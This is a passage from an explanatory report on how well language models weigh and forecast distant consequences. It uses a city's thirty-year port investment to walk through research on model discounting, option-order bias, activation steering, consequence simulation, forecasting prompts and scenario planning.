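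It is less clear which discounting curve models follow by default. Fish and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that found evidence of hyperbolic discounting. In that experiment, models chose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 paid one to sixty months later. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic fit was better in larger models. The analysis left out models whose choices produced no consistent curve, so it can't show how common such models are.

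Inconsistent choices about waiting may be quite common. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not even wait more often when the reward for waiting was larger or the delay was shorter. That study included small models such as Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, which may explain much of why its results were less orderly than those of Fish and colleagues.

Telling a model to take the long view doesn't reliably help either. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models a list of eight choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked for the number of the first one where they would wait. They repeated this after telling the models to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented". Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both of which reason before answering, shifted by nearly as much as the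 test allowed. Those two models also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister, and less patient when told to imagine living through a disaster. GPT-4o shifted in the wrong direction, and its answers, like those of a small Llama model, varied almost at random. Grok-3 gave the same answer every time.

This test is far too coarse to separate the discount rates that matter for a port. Someone indifferent between 19 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks has a yearly discount rate of about 95%, since (20/19)¹³ = 1.95. Models with yearly rates of 3% and 50% would both wait. The format may also have made the models look worse than they were, because Mazyaki and colleagues asked only for a number, while Fish and colleagues asked for reasoning. GPT-4o looked fairly consistent in one test and nearly random in the other.

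### The same model can look patient or impatient

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure how steeply people discount future rewards. It has 27 choices between money today and more money after some number of days. The models' discount rates (k) were between 0.0016 and 0.0041 a day, compared with 0.013 for ordinary people, so the models discounted three to eight times less steeply. The threefold figure comes from a small model that the researchers had told to play a heroin patient. Without that role, the models discounted five to eight times less steeply than people.

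The researchers then varied the later sum, up to twenty times the amount offered today, until the model switched its choice. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, had a median k of 0.018 and a mean of 0.076, so it was less patient than people. It did worse when it had to write out its reasoning first. It turned down $85 in a week for $31 today, citing possible inflation, and still chose the $31 when the alternative was $620. In another case, playing the heroin patient, it wrote that it would prefer $14 today but then answered "later". The larger Qwen3-8B, by contrast, became easier to persuade to wait when it wrote out its reasoning.

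A small model gave patient answers to one set of questions and impatient answers to a closely related set, and the detailed search covered only two models from the same family. We therefore can't conclude that models are more patient than people.

The questionnaire figures also give absurd results when applied to the port. With k at 0.0016 a day, the most patient result, $100 million in thirty years is worth $5.4 million today, well below the $13 million it is worth at a yearly discount rate of 7%. With the human figure, it is worth about $0.7 million, and no city that plans harbours decades ahead can be using such a curve. A curve fitted to choices over days evidently doesn't describe how anyone values outcomes decades away.

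### An option that arrives too late

Some answers about time are wrong at any discount rate. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked models to choose for a household between $20,000 in six months and a sum of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. They told the models to pick the option with the greatest benefit within a stated period. If that period is two years, the larger sum arrives too late to count, so the right answer is $20,000 however patient the household is. Thirty models each answered 960 of these questions, with different periods, sums and wordings.

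Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the small Alibaba model, chose the sum that would arrive too late in 47% of cases when the period was one year, 50% when it was two and 53% when it was five. These rates are close to half because the model nearly always picked whichever option was listed first. Swapping the order changed its answer at least 94% of the time for these periods, while the size of the later sum made almost no difference. An earlier version of the model was more consistent but more often wrong. With a two-year period, 82% of the time it chose money that would arrive eight years too late.

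Several frontier models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and the Claude family, chose correctly 95 to 100% of the time. The Claude models switched sharply at ten years, as correct reasoning would produce, because the larger sum arrives after ten years. Rios-Sialer and colleagues doubt that these models were reasoning about delivery dates, both because the cutoff was so sharp and because the smaller Claude models' answers began to depend on the order of the options at twenty and fifty years. Moving the delivery date to seven years would help to settle the question, since models that compare dates should then switch at seven.

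The order of the options also mattered when no period was stated. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the larger, later sum every time it was listed second, but only 23% of the time when it was listed first. Claude Opus 4.7 chose it 96% of the time when it was second and 92% when it was first. Haiku's average of 62% could easily be mistaken for a mild preference for the long term. A city that asks a model only once whether to build the large terminal or the small one may get an answer that depends on which it mentioned first.

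The deadline test is easy to pass because the question states both delivery dates, so a model only has to compare them with the deadline. It doesn't have to work out that a railway might cut its freight service ten years after a shipping line leaves.

### Changing the preference from inside

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for where in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 the choice between sooner and later forms. The model processes text through 36 layers in sequence. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from elsewhere in the text, and another component that processes each position separately. The researchers took pairs of prompts on which the model favored different options, copied one component's internal numbers from one run into the other, and measured how much the model's preference shifted. This method and three others all pointed to the second half of the layers,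 with the attention component of layer 24 especially important.

By the end of the user's message, the model's activations ordered time limits from seconds to centuries. Over the next few tokens, which mark the start of the model's reply, this ordering turned into a split between sooner and later. The model therefore has more information about time than its answers suggest, so a poor answer doesn't prove that it failed to represent the time limit. The same layers also carry information about how reliable a chain of reasoning is, so they aren't devoted only to time preference.

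The researchers then tried steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal numbers while it runs. They got the pattern by training a simple classifier to tell short-term choices from long-term ones. At the best setting, the odds of a long-term completion against a short-term one rose 3.4-fold, from about 1.2:1 to about 4:1. Reversing the pattern pushed the model towards the short term. The classifier was most accurate at layer 26, but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22.

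Steering also changed what the model wrote. The researchers gave the model 13 open questions, such as what a team facing a major challenge should focus on, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate the answers from −10 (extremely short-term) to +10 (extremely long-term). Steering in one direction raised the average rating by up to 2.7 points, and steering in the other lowered it by up to 5.7. Slightly stronger steering made the text incoherent.

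These ratings are weak evidence that steering improved the advice. Nobody checked them against human ratings, and Claude had instructions to look for words about time. The steered answers contained phrases such as "future-ready", which would raise the score even if the model hadn't reasoned about any particular future. The experiment covered one small model, and the data used to search for the relevant layers came from financial choices. Steering also requires access to a model's internal numbers, which the companies behind the leading chatbots don't offer. For now, the city would do better to write "use a discount rate of 3%" in its question.

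### From money over months to policy over decades

Choices about money over months are weak evidence of how a model would weigh a harbour over decades. Money can earn interest, but the benefits of a working port can't be deposited in a savings account. A model may choose $100 now over $103 in a year only because savings accounts pay more than 3%, in which case the test measures its knowledge of banking. Many of the people who will use the port in 2056 are also different from those who will pay for it, so how much weight to give their benefits is partly an ethical question. That question doesn't arise when one person chooses between two sums. Fish and colleagues treat their scores mainly as a way to rank models, and leave open whether the exact rates apply in other settings.

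The money tests are still useful for finding models that have no stable preference, though passing them is much less informative than failing. If swapping two options changes a model's answer to a two-line question, its advice on a thirty-year investment deserves little trust.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, come closer to the city's problem, because they had models weigh public policies over thirty years. They created profiles of a hundred imaginary American voters and asked four models to vote for them in two ways. As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it judged what would be best for the voter. In one version of the trustee method, the model scored the voter's welfare from 0 to 100 under a "yes" and under a "no", for each of six five-year periods. The researchers combined the scores as

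U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅,

where u₀ is the score for the first five years, u₅ is the score for the last five, and α is between 0 and 1. The vote went to the option with the higher total.

Suppose a "yes" to the port scores 10 points lower than a "no" in the first five years, because of higher taxes, and 4 points higher in each later period. With α at 0.5, the later gains add up to 3.9 points and the vote is "no". With α at 0.8 (a discount rate of about 4.6% a year), they add up to 10.8 and the vote is "yes". This method lets anyone see whether the scores or the weights decided the vote.

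On five subjects where experts largely agree, such as cutting carbon emissions and the safety of genetically modified food, giving more weight to the long term moved the votes towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% when the models voted as delegates to nearly 100%. On fifteen contested policies, giving more weight to the long term moved the votes towards the model's default opinion, which is the one it gave when asked without any voter in mind. GPT-4o's agreement with its default rose from 63% to 83%. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

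The reassuring first result and the worrying second one may have the same cause. On every subject with an expert consensus, the models' default opinion already matched the experts'. Asking about the long term may therefore have led the models to replace the voter's opinion with their own, which in some cases was also the experts' opinion. To test this, the researchers would need subjects on which a model's default opinion is wrong. The experiment also didn't check the welfare scores for years 25 to 30 against outcomes, so it isn't known whether they mean anything.

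This matters for the port because a model may generally favor or oppose large public works. If the city asks it to put more weight on the long term, that opinion may take the place of knowledge it lacks about the 2040s. No published study seems to have followed a model's advice on pensions, climate or infrastructure long enough to see how it turned out, and none could yet have done so over decades.

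### Consequences that nobody mentioned

All of these tests of weight give the model the later outcome or have it score one. In practice, thinking of the outcome at all is often the hard part. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, built a set of 100 requests to test this. The requests, on subjects such as education, work and relationships, contain nothing openly harmful, but acting on a model's answer could cause harm that isn't obvious at first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the requests, and human annotators checked whether the supposed chain of harm made sense and gave each request its final label.

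The researchers also proposed a way to help a model notice such harm, by simulating how its advice might spread through society. For the port, the simulation would work roughly like this:

1. The model drafts its advice, which might be to build the large terminal.
2. A second model lists events that could follow, such as the railway adding freight trains, and then events that could follow from those, such as a neighbouring harbour cutting its prices. It labels each event by likelihood, severity and timing.
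3. The system picks out the events that are most likely and most severe, and the second model names groups they would affect, such as residents beside the railway.
4. The second model describes how each group would be affected and what its members might worry about.
5. The first model rewrites its advice using this feedback.

This method made the model more than 20% better at recognising the indirectly harmful requests. Asking it to reason step by step, or to choose the best of several answers, helped less. The researchers also compared rewritten answers on three existing safety tests, with GPT-4o as the judge. The rewritten answers won 92%, 76% and 54% of the comparisons against answers from a debate between several copies of a model. The researchers then trained the model on rewritten answers so that it could give similar ones without running the simulation each time. The trained model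 still beat the alternatives, though with more ties.

Those win rates are weaker evidence of foresight than they seem. The three safety tests consist largely of openly harmful requests, for which a good answer is usually a refusal, and a model can recognize that without simulating society. The win rates came from a version of Vicuna without the usual safety training, so it had a lot of room to improve. When GPT-4o-mini played both roles, the win rates against debate on the second and third tests fell to 61% and 50%. The 100 indirect requests are a better test, but the set is small, and a language model wrote it, so it may leave out the kinds of harm that language models tend to miss.

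The simulation also labels any event that would come years later "long-term", so it groups events three years away with events thirty years away. Each likelihood label describes how likely an event is if the earlier events in its chain have happened. Five steps that are each 70% likely therefore have only a 17% chance of all happening (0.7⁵), even though together they make a convincing story. The researchers acknowledge that the method doesn't properly model uncertainty.

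The main weakness is that the simulator is itself a language model. If it tends to extend present trends, its chains of events will too, and rewriting the advice will only make the mistake look better supported. When Sun and colleagues sorted the errors they observed in simulated events, about 72% were causal, meaning that one event didn't plausibly lead to the next, and only 5% were errors of timing. This suggests that the links between events are the weakest part, though it doesn't show how often errors occurred.

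They offer one historical case as evidence that the simulator can anticipate real events. They described, without names or dates, a carmaker considering software to detect emissions tests. The model first explained how to build the software, but advised against it after the simulator listed an official investigation and a public outcry as consequences. The case closely matches the Volkswagen scandal that became public in 2015. That scandal was almost certainly in the simulator's training data, and the simulator could have recognised it without the names, so the case may not show that it can anticipate events.

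A model may identify a delayed consequence and still not act on it. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had sixteen frontier models run a simulated wholesale business for 90 days. Only three did better than a fixed rule for buying stock. The models often correctly diagnosed a problem in their notes but failed to change their purchases in time. Although 90 days is much shorter than thirty years, the result shows why counting the consequences a model mentions isn't enough.

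### A test of advice on the port

The city can test both whether the model notices distant consequences and how much weight it gives them by varying how long it says the terminal will be used. It could tell the model that the city's lease on the site lasts five years, or thirty, and keep every other word the same. Each version needs perhaps twenty runs, each in a new conversation, with "build" mentioned first in half of them.

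A question that tests how much weight a model gives to later years should include all the figures. Suppose the terminal costs $30 million now, earns $2 million at the end of each year and is worth nothing when the lease ends, and the city's discount rate is 3%. The earnings are worth 2 × (1 − 1.03⁻ⁿ)/0.03 million dollars today, where n is the number of years. That is about $9 million for five years and $39 million for thirty, so the recommendation should change from "don't build" to "build". The city should also try lease lengths in between. The right answer changes at just over twenty years, so a model that starts recommending the terminal at ten years is applying a cutoff of its own.

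The question has to state the discount rate. At 7%, thirty years of earnings are worth only $25 million, so "don't build" is the right answer for both leases. Without a stated rate, nobody could tell whether a model gave that answer because it used a reasonable discount rate or because it ignored the lease. The city can then leave the rate out of another set of questions to see which rate the model applies by default.

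To test whether the model notices consequences by itself, the city should leave out the earnings and describe the port as an ordinary client would, with its traffic, contracts, channel depth and railway. Before anyone sees the model's answers, a few port planners should list the consequences they would expect good advice to mention. As in the earlier check of a forecast's reasons, two people who don't know which lease an answer is about estimate when each consequence in it would occur. A tester then rules out one consequence at a time in new conversations to see whether the advice changes. The invented results below are for four items on the planners' list.

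| Consequence | Earliest year | Named for 5-year lease | Named for 30-year lease | Does ruling it out change the 30-year advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building work closes a berth | 2027 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main shipping contracts end | 2030 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ships outgrow the channel | 2038 | No | Yes | No |
| Railway cuts freight after a line leaves | 2042 | No | No | Not tested |

In this example, the model never mentioned the railway. It mentioned the channel, but may not have used it in forming its advice. The lack of change doesn't prove this, because a real consequence can be too small to alter a decision, as with the closed berth. The planners should therefore also specify in advance which items ought to affect the advice. A model could cover their whole list by naming fifty consequences, so the score should also fall for each one the planners judge irrelevant or implausible.

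In some test cases, the right answer should be the short-term one. Otherwise the test would reward a model that always favours the distant future, and such a model would give bad advice to anyone with urgent needs. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should offer a chatbot mode that serves users' long-term well-being instead of seeking their approval of the next reply. But the authors want users to choose this mode themselves, and they list avoiding paternalism among the mode's principles. They also treat the period over which to measure well-being as something that has to be chosen.

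For example, a café owner near the harbour who plans to retire in four years might ask whether to spend her savings on moving next to the new terminal. She may reasonably care little about trade in 2056. The model should get full marks if it advises her to stay but mentions that the new site could be much busier by the 2040s, which would matter if she wants to leave the business to her children.

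## Prompts and scenario methods for questions about distant decades

If a model does badly on these tests, the easiest remedy is to change the prompt. The city can't retrain a commercial model, but it controls what the model reads and the order in which it works through a question. Most methods for doing this come from research on human forecasters or from corporate planning departments. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of them improves a language model's forecasts decades ahead, so the argument for them relies on short-range results and arithmetic.

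### Eight steps for one question

Suppose the city wants to know how likely it is to end up with a terminal it can't fill.

1. Fix a measurable outcome and a date, such as whether the port handles fewer than 500,000 containers in 2056, according to its annual report.
2. Update the model's picture of the present. Paste in last year's traffic, the dates when contracts end, the depth of the channel and what rival harbours are building.
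3. Ask for a base rate over periods of the same length, before the model discusses this port. Suppose that six of forty comparable ports had less than half their original traffic thirty years later, which is 15%.
4. List what could break the trend, and what is already settled.
5. Break the question into conditional steps, such as whether the main shipping line leaves and what happens to traffic if it does.
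6. Write several contrasting scenarios for 2056.
7. Work backwards from an end state. Tell the model that it is 2056 and the port handles 400,000 containers, and ask how this came about, with a year for each event. Then do the same for a port that handles three million.
8. Return to probabilities. Put the original question again in a new conversation, with the earlier results pasted in, and check that the chances of exclusive outcomes add up to 100%. The hazard and range checks described earlier apply to these numbers too.

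For the second step, figures are safer than headlines, which can shift a model away from a correct forecast. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (Soru and Marshall, 2025) gives some evidence that an update helps. Its system supplied GPT-4o with trends drawn from about 45,000 recent articles. On 72 test forecasts made about 240 days ahead, the system had a Brier score of 0.186, compared with 0.236 for GPT-4o alone. But the system also averaged over the model's possible answers and corrected its calibration, so the trends may explain only part of the improvement.

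The third step specifies periods of the same length because converting a rate from shorter periods requires an assumption. If 4% of ports lose half their traffic in any five years, assuming a constant hazard gives 22% over thirty years (1 − 0.96⁶). The figure in the thirty-year records is 15%, perhaps because some ports recover. The city should supply those records or ask the model to name the ports, since it can easily invent a count.

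The list in the fourth step should include what Pierre Wack, who helped develop scenario planning at the oil company Shell, called predetermined elements. These are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For instance, everyone who will be over thirty in 2056 has already been born, and sea level in 2050 depends little on future emissions. Scenarios don't need to vary such elements much.

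In the fifth step, the model might give a 25% chance that the line leaves, a 45% chance of traffic below half if it does, and a 5% chance if it stays. That comes to 0.25 × 0.45 + 0.75 × 0.05, or 15%, which matches the base rate. The match is reassuring only if the model hadn't seen the base rate, because otherwise it could have chosen numbers to match it.

### Do such prompts improve accuracy?

The largest test suggests that prompts make little difference to accuracy, at least for forecasts a few weeks ahead. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four models 100 questions from ForecastBench. A control prompt asked only for a probability, and 37 other prompts each added one idea. The table gives the estimated effect of seven of them on the Brier score. For comparison, the models' average scores ranged from 0.208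 to 0.227.

| What the prompt added | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Frequency-based reasoning | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Work backwards from success and from failure | −0.008 |
| Imagine different scenarios | −0.007 |
| Break the event into parts | +0.007 |
| Apply Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

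In the main analysis, only the last two effects were statistically significant, and both were harmful. The two base-rate prompts did significantly better than the control in a simpler analysis, but that analysis ignored that many of the forecasts concerned the same questions. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the Bayesian prompt led models to imitate the form of Bayesian updating without doing the reasoning.

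They then tried combinations of prompts and added two models that reason before they answer, o1 and o1-mini. Combining scenarios with working backwards gave no benefit (+0.004). A prompt written by a superforecaster made forecasts significantly worse (+0.023). It had the model state its odds, think of two or three statements that would change them, give new odds assuming each statement was true, and then settle on a final answer. The fifth step also uses conditional probabilities, so it may make forecasts worse too.

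The prompt didn't have the model estimate how likely those statements were, or how likely the outcome would be if they were false. Without those numbers, nobody can repeat the calculation that gave 15% for the port. The average forecast under this prompt was 50%, while the models' averages across all the prompts ranged from about 42% to 45%. Perhaps the models gave too much weight to conditions they had just imagined.

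All the questions resolved in December 2024, within about three weeks of the date of the question set. One was whether a French weather station would be warmer on 15 December than on 8 December. Listing what could break a thirty-year trend can't help answer that. The instruction to work backwards told the model to imagine itself a year ahead, long after the questions had resolved. The study is therefore good evidence against expecting much from a clever prompt on short-range questions, but only weak evidence for questions about 2056. Newer models already reason at length without being told to, so a prompt that only encourages reasoning probably adds even less now.

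A randomised experiment with people covered a somewhat longer period. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, assigned forecasters to about 45 minutes of training in scenarios, the same amount in probability, or none. Their questions stayed open for 102 days on average. Scenario training improved accuracy, and probability training, which covered base rates and averaging several estimates, improved it more. Among people working alone, the average Brier score in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. (Their version of the score runs from 0 to 2, so these figures are about twice as large as they would be on the scale used elsewhere here.)

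The scenario training also taught people not to overpredict change and not to let the chances of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100%. So the experiment supports writing scenarios with those precautions, but doesn't show what happens without them.

### What scenario planning was for

Wack was head of planning at Shell's French company before he joined the group's planning team. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), he and his colleague Ted Newland came to define scenario planning at Shell during the oil crises of the 1970s, and the practice was never really about predicting the future. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) observed that forecast-based planning had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that forecasting errors had since become more frequent and sometimes dramatic.

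Wack wanted scenarios to change how Shell's managers pictured the world. He wrote that scenarios which failed to do so would be "like water on a stone", as quoted in The Systems Thinker's *Scenario-Based Planning*. The planners had prepared a range of scenarios, from one in which oil-producing countries restricted supply to one in which growth continued. When the embargo came in 1973, Shell's leaders had already thought through a disruption. This is the method's most famous success, but it is a single case, and a company that prepares several scenarios has a good chance of including one that resembles what happens.

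Scenarios describe different paths to different futures, rather than high and low versions of the same forecast. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) treats oil prices of $20 and $40 a barrel, for example, as two forecasts under different assumptions. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) collects the usual criteria for scenarios. Each should be plausible, free of contradictions, relevant to the decision and a challenge to what the organisation expects, and the scenarios should differ from one another in structure. Plausible here means only that the scenario could happen, and planners don't rank the scenarios by likelihood.

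### A grid for the port

Abdelwahed and colleagues summarise the management scholar Paul Schoemaker's method, which starts by naming the organisation and its decision. Planners then often choose the two drivers of change that seem most uncertain and combine them into four scenarios. For the city deciding whether to build the large terminal, the two drivers might be whether the main shipping line stays, and whether long-distance trade keeps growing or factories move closer to their customers.

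| 2056 | Long-distance trade keeps growing | Factories move closer to customers |
|---|---|---|
| The main line stays | Full berths: 2.5 million containers, after the city has dredged the channel twice | Quiet harbour: 900,000 containers, mostly on smaller ships, with half the large terminal empty |
| The main line leaves | Feeder port: 700,000 containers, brought on small ships from a deeper harbour | Surplus quay: 300,000 containers, no rail freight since 2042, and land for sale |

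A model can fill in such a grid in seconds, so the city should spend its time comparing plans across the four boxes. The large terminal pays off only in "Full berths". A smaller terminal with land in reserve loses some traffic in that box while the city expands it, but leaves much less unused quay in the other three. A planner who looked only at the present trend would see just the first box and miss the case for reserving land.

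The four boxes in the grid aren't necessarily equally likely. If the line has a 25% chance of leaving and factories independently have a 30% chance of moving, the probabilities are 52.5% for "Full berths", 22.5% for "Quiet harbour", 17.5% for "Feeder port" and 7.5% for "Surplus quay". If the chances of traffic below 500,000 in those futures are 2%, 10%, 25% and 90%, the overall chance is about 14%.

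The drivers probably aren't independent, because a shipping line has more reason to leave when trade shrinks. If its chance of leaving is 20% when trade grows and 37% when factories move, its overall chance stays at about 25%, but the probability of "Surplus quay" rises from 7.5% to 11% and the total to about 16%. The model should estimate these links explicitly, because they are easy to forget when using a grid.

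Working backwards complements the grid, which describes where the port ends up but little of how it gets there. Starting from "Surplus quay", a model has to explain why the railway gave up in 2042, which might require the main line to leave in the 2030s. The scenario needs changing if the model can't find a sequence of events that fits into thirty years, but finding one easily shows only that the scenario is possible.

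### Machines that write scenarios

The first language models to write scenarios were fluent, but dates had almost no effect on what they wrote. In *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4*, Kozachek (2023) gave these three models human-written examples from public institutions' reports and had them write one-sentence scenarios about Europe in 2030, 2040 and 2050. When 42 experts rated a random selection without knowing the sources, they couldn't reliably tell the models' scenarios from the human ones, and they rated the human ones the least human-like.

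None of the models distinguished between the three dates. GPT-4 described renewable hydrogen as a "mainstream" energy carrier by 2030, a "vital" one by 2040 and "an integral part" of the energy landscape by 2050. GPT-3.5 wrote the same sentence about hydrogen for all three years. This is a clear case of horizon collapse. The experts' ratings did not reveal it because they measured only how human the sentences seemed.

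Those models are long out of date, and a single sentence leaves little room to show what twenty years would change. Kozachek also didn't measure how much the human scenarios differed between dates. Her result is a reason to compare a newer model's scenarios for 2036 and 2056, but it can't show how that model would do.

Polyscene, the system Abdelwahed and colleagues built, produces varied scenarios with a logic-based planning program instead of a language model. An analyst lists the actors, the actions each can take, and the conditions and effects of each action, then chooses the drivers and a maximum number of events. The program searches for every combination of driver values that some acceptable chain of events can reach, and returns one story for each. It rejects contradictions, such as an embargo by a cartel that has split up, and futures in which no driver changes.

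In one test, the researchers described relations among six countries as of 1 January 2021 and allowed five events. The scenarios put five of the fifteen possible pairs of countries at war. By January 2026, three of those five pairs had fought, and no others had. The two that had not fought included Iran and Ukraine. Five pairs chosen at random would have included all three warring pairs about 2% of the time (10/455). But the researchers chose the countries and wrote the rules after the wars had started, so hindsight may have helped, and they present the comparison as an illustration.

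Their shipping tests are closer to the city's problem. For the Suez Canal, the Panama Canal, Baltimore and the Strait of Hormuz, they asked how a disruption could affect a company's stocks. The Baltimore set included a closed port with ships diverted elsewhere, as happened after a ship hit the Key Bridge in March 2024. The Panama set included a diversion but gave the wrong cause. The actual cause was drought, which reduced traffic, and the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by rail. The researchers' model had no railway, so its scenarios could not include this route.

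The Suez set missed the factory stoppages of January 2024 because a stoppage takes more than the five events the limit allowed. Raising the limit to seven added no new outcomes. A port's decline over thirty years could easily take as many steps as a stoppage, so an analyst might miss it with a limit of five. The tests covered five years and show that a program can search possible futures systematically, but Polyscene doesn't estimate how likely those futures are. A language model could suggest missing actions, such as moving cargo by rail, for an analyst to add.

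### How a detailed story raises a probability

Scenarios can make forecasts worse. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), argued that people judge the description of an event, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In their theory, the judged probability of A as opposed to B is

P(A, B) = s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)),

where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Splitting an event into named parts tends to increase its total support, because each part is a reminder of something the general description left vague. If "traffic halves" has a support of 15 and "traffic doesn't halve" has 85, the judged probability is 15%. If naming four causes raises the first figure to 26, it becomes 26/(26 + 85), or 23%, although nothing about the port has changed. Naming ways in which the port could keep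 its traffic has the opposite effect.

Tetlock tested scenario exercises on the experts in his Expert Political Judgment project. One exercise, held around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, was about whether Canada would break up. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts first gave probabilities that added up to 100%. They then considered many detailed combinations of election results, referendum outcomes, economic downturns and levels of acrimony, and the probabilities they gave these added up to 158% on average.

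The probabilities given by the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many different ideas, added up to 209%. Foxes had been better forecasters than "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything, but they were no more accurate after they adjusted their probabilities to add up to 100%. Econlib (2006) reports that the scenario exercises, which also covered Japan's economy, led people to raise their probabilities for events that never happened. Open-minded specialists were the most susceptible, perhaps because they knew enough to make every story convincing.

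Psychologists disagree about the cause. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) attributes such patterns to random noise in otherwise sound reasoning. Noise tends to push low probabilities up, since there is more room above 5% than below it, and splitting a question into four parts adds that error four times. Detail can also lower an estimate. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) describes an experiment in which people judged death from disease less likely when the question named pneumonia, an unlikely case, and then the remaining diseases. Asking whether traffic could halve "because of an earthquake or for any other reason" might therefore make a halving seem less likely.

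These were experiments on people, and a model may behave differently. The city can easily test its own model by asking about the whole event and its parts in separate conversations.

### Reconciling 15% with 26%

Suppose the city does this. The model gives a 15% chance that traffic in 2056 is below half its 2026 level. In four more conversations, it gives the chance that traffic falls that far mainly because of one particular cause: 8% for the departure of the main shipping line, 7% for factories moving closer to customers, 6% for the loss of the railway and 5% for storm damage. A fall can have only one main cause, so the overall chance should be at least the sum of these four chances, 26%. The model gave 15%, so at least one of the five answers is wrong.

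Rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 100% is a poor solution. The four causes and the 85% chance that traffic doesn't halve add up to 111%, and dividing each by 1.11 only lowers the chance of halving from 26% to 23%. Most of the inflation remains because only one side of the question was split into stories. Shrinking the four causes until they add up to 15% avoids this, but it leaves no room for unlisted causes and assumes that the model's estimates for all four were too high by the same proportion.

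Checking each part against its own record works better. Six of the forty comparable ports lost half their traffic, and the city can look up why.

| Main cause of halving | Model's separate answer | Comparable ports | Reconciled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main shipping line leaves | 8% | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 7.5% |
| Factories move closer to customers | 7% | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 4.5% |
| Railway stops carrying freight | 6% | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 2.5% |
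| Storm damage | 5% | 0 of 40 | 0.5% |
| Anything else | Not asked | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 2% |
| Total | 26% | 6 of 40 (15%) | 17% |

The model's estimate for the shipping line was about right, and most of the excess came from the other three causes. The city allows 0.5% for storms, since forty ports without a case don't prove that the risk is zero, and subtracts that from "anything else". It adds two percentage points for factories because, in this example, several local manufacturers have already announced moves, which the older records wouldn't reflect. Each of the forty ports accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so the final 17% is far from precise, but each departure from the base rate now has a reason that people can dispute.

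Estimates of the parts can also reveal a mistake in the overall estimate. If the city had learned that a new bridge would keep large ships out of this port, the thirty-year records of ports without such a bridge would be a poor guide, and a total well above 15% could be correct.

### Preparing without an accurate forecast

Scenarios can be useful even when they don't improve probability estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts about advanced AI, recommends planning for a range of futures instead of optimising for a single estimate. It notes that governments plan for rare disasters, and that preparing for an inconvenient future often produces tools that are useful in milder ones. For example, a port that can lease out part of its terminal if it permanently loses its main customer will also cope better with a brief recession.

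Scenarios may not broaden planners' thinking as reliably as their reputation suggests. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence that scenarios counter tunnel vision and anchoring as mixed. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which using language models substantially changed the breadth and depth of people's thinking about strategic decisions, but didn't necessarily make their predictions more accurate. Even if their predictions don't improve, planners might still learn about a danger worth preparing for.

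Scenarios can also suggest forecasts that can be scored soon. In an interview with Stratfor, Tetlock contrasted a broad scenario, in which AI disrupts white-collar work by 2040 or 2050, with narrow questions about how many radiology or accounting jobs automation will eliminate in the next few years. His company, Good Judgment, has worked on linking the two. For "Feeder port", the city could ask whether the main line will order ships too deep for the channel by 2028. If it does, the city should raise its probability for that scenario by an amount it chose before knowing the answer.

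Publishing the probabilities is also risky because a forecast can influence decision-makers and so help bring about what it predicts, as Pérez-Ortiz (2024) warns in *From Prediction to Foresight*. For example, a shipping line that reads about a 26% chance of collapse might start looking for another harbour.

The city still needs rough probabilities to decide how much to spend on each danger. Suppose it can pay $2 million extra to design the terminal so that half of it could be converted to other uses, which would save $20 million in today's money if traffic halves. The design is worth paying for if the chance of halving is above 10%, so the city should choose it whether it believes 15%, 17% or 26%. If the design cost $4 million extra, the threshold would be 20%, and the city would have to work out which estimate to believe.

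## Training models on forecasts that have been resolved

Unlike prompting, training changes the model itself. A developer can use reinforcement learning to train a model on forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known, while showing it only evidence that predates those outcomes. Several teams have done this since 2025, and their models became better at forecasting days or weeks ahead. Nobody seems to have shown that the improvement extends to forecasts decades ahead.

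### One round of training

Suppose a developer wants to train a model whose knowledge cutoff is the end of 2025. The developer would repeat these steps for thousands of questions:

1. Find a question that resolved after the cutoff, such as whether the port handled more than 90,000 containers in March 2026.
2. Choose a forecast date, perhaps 1 March, and give the model only news and figures from before it.
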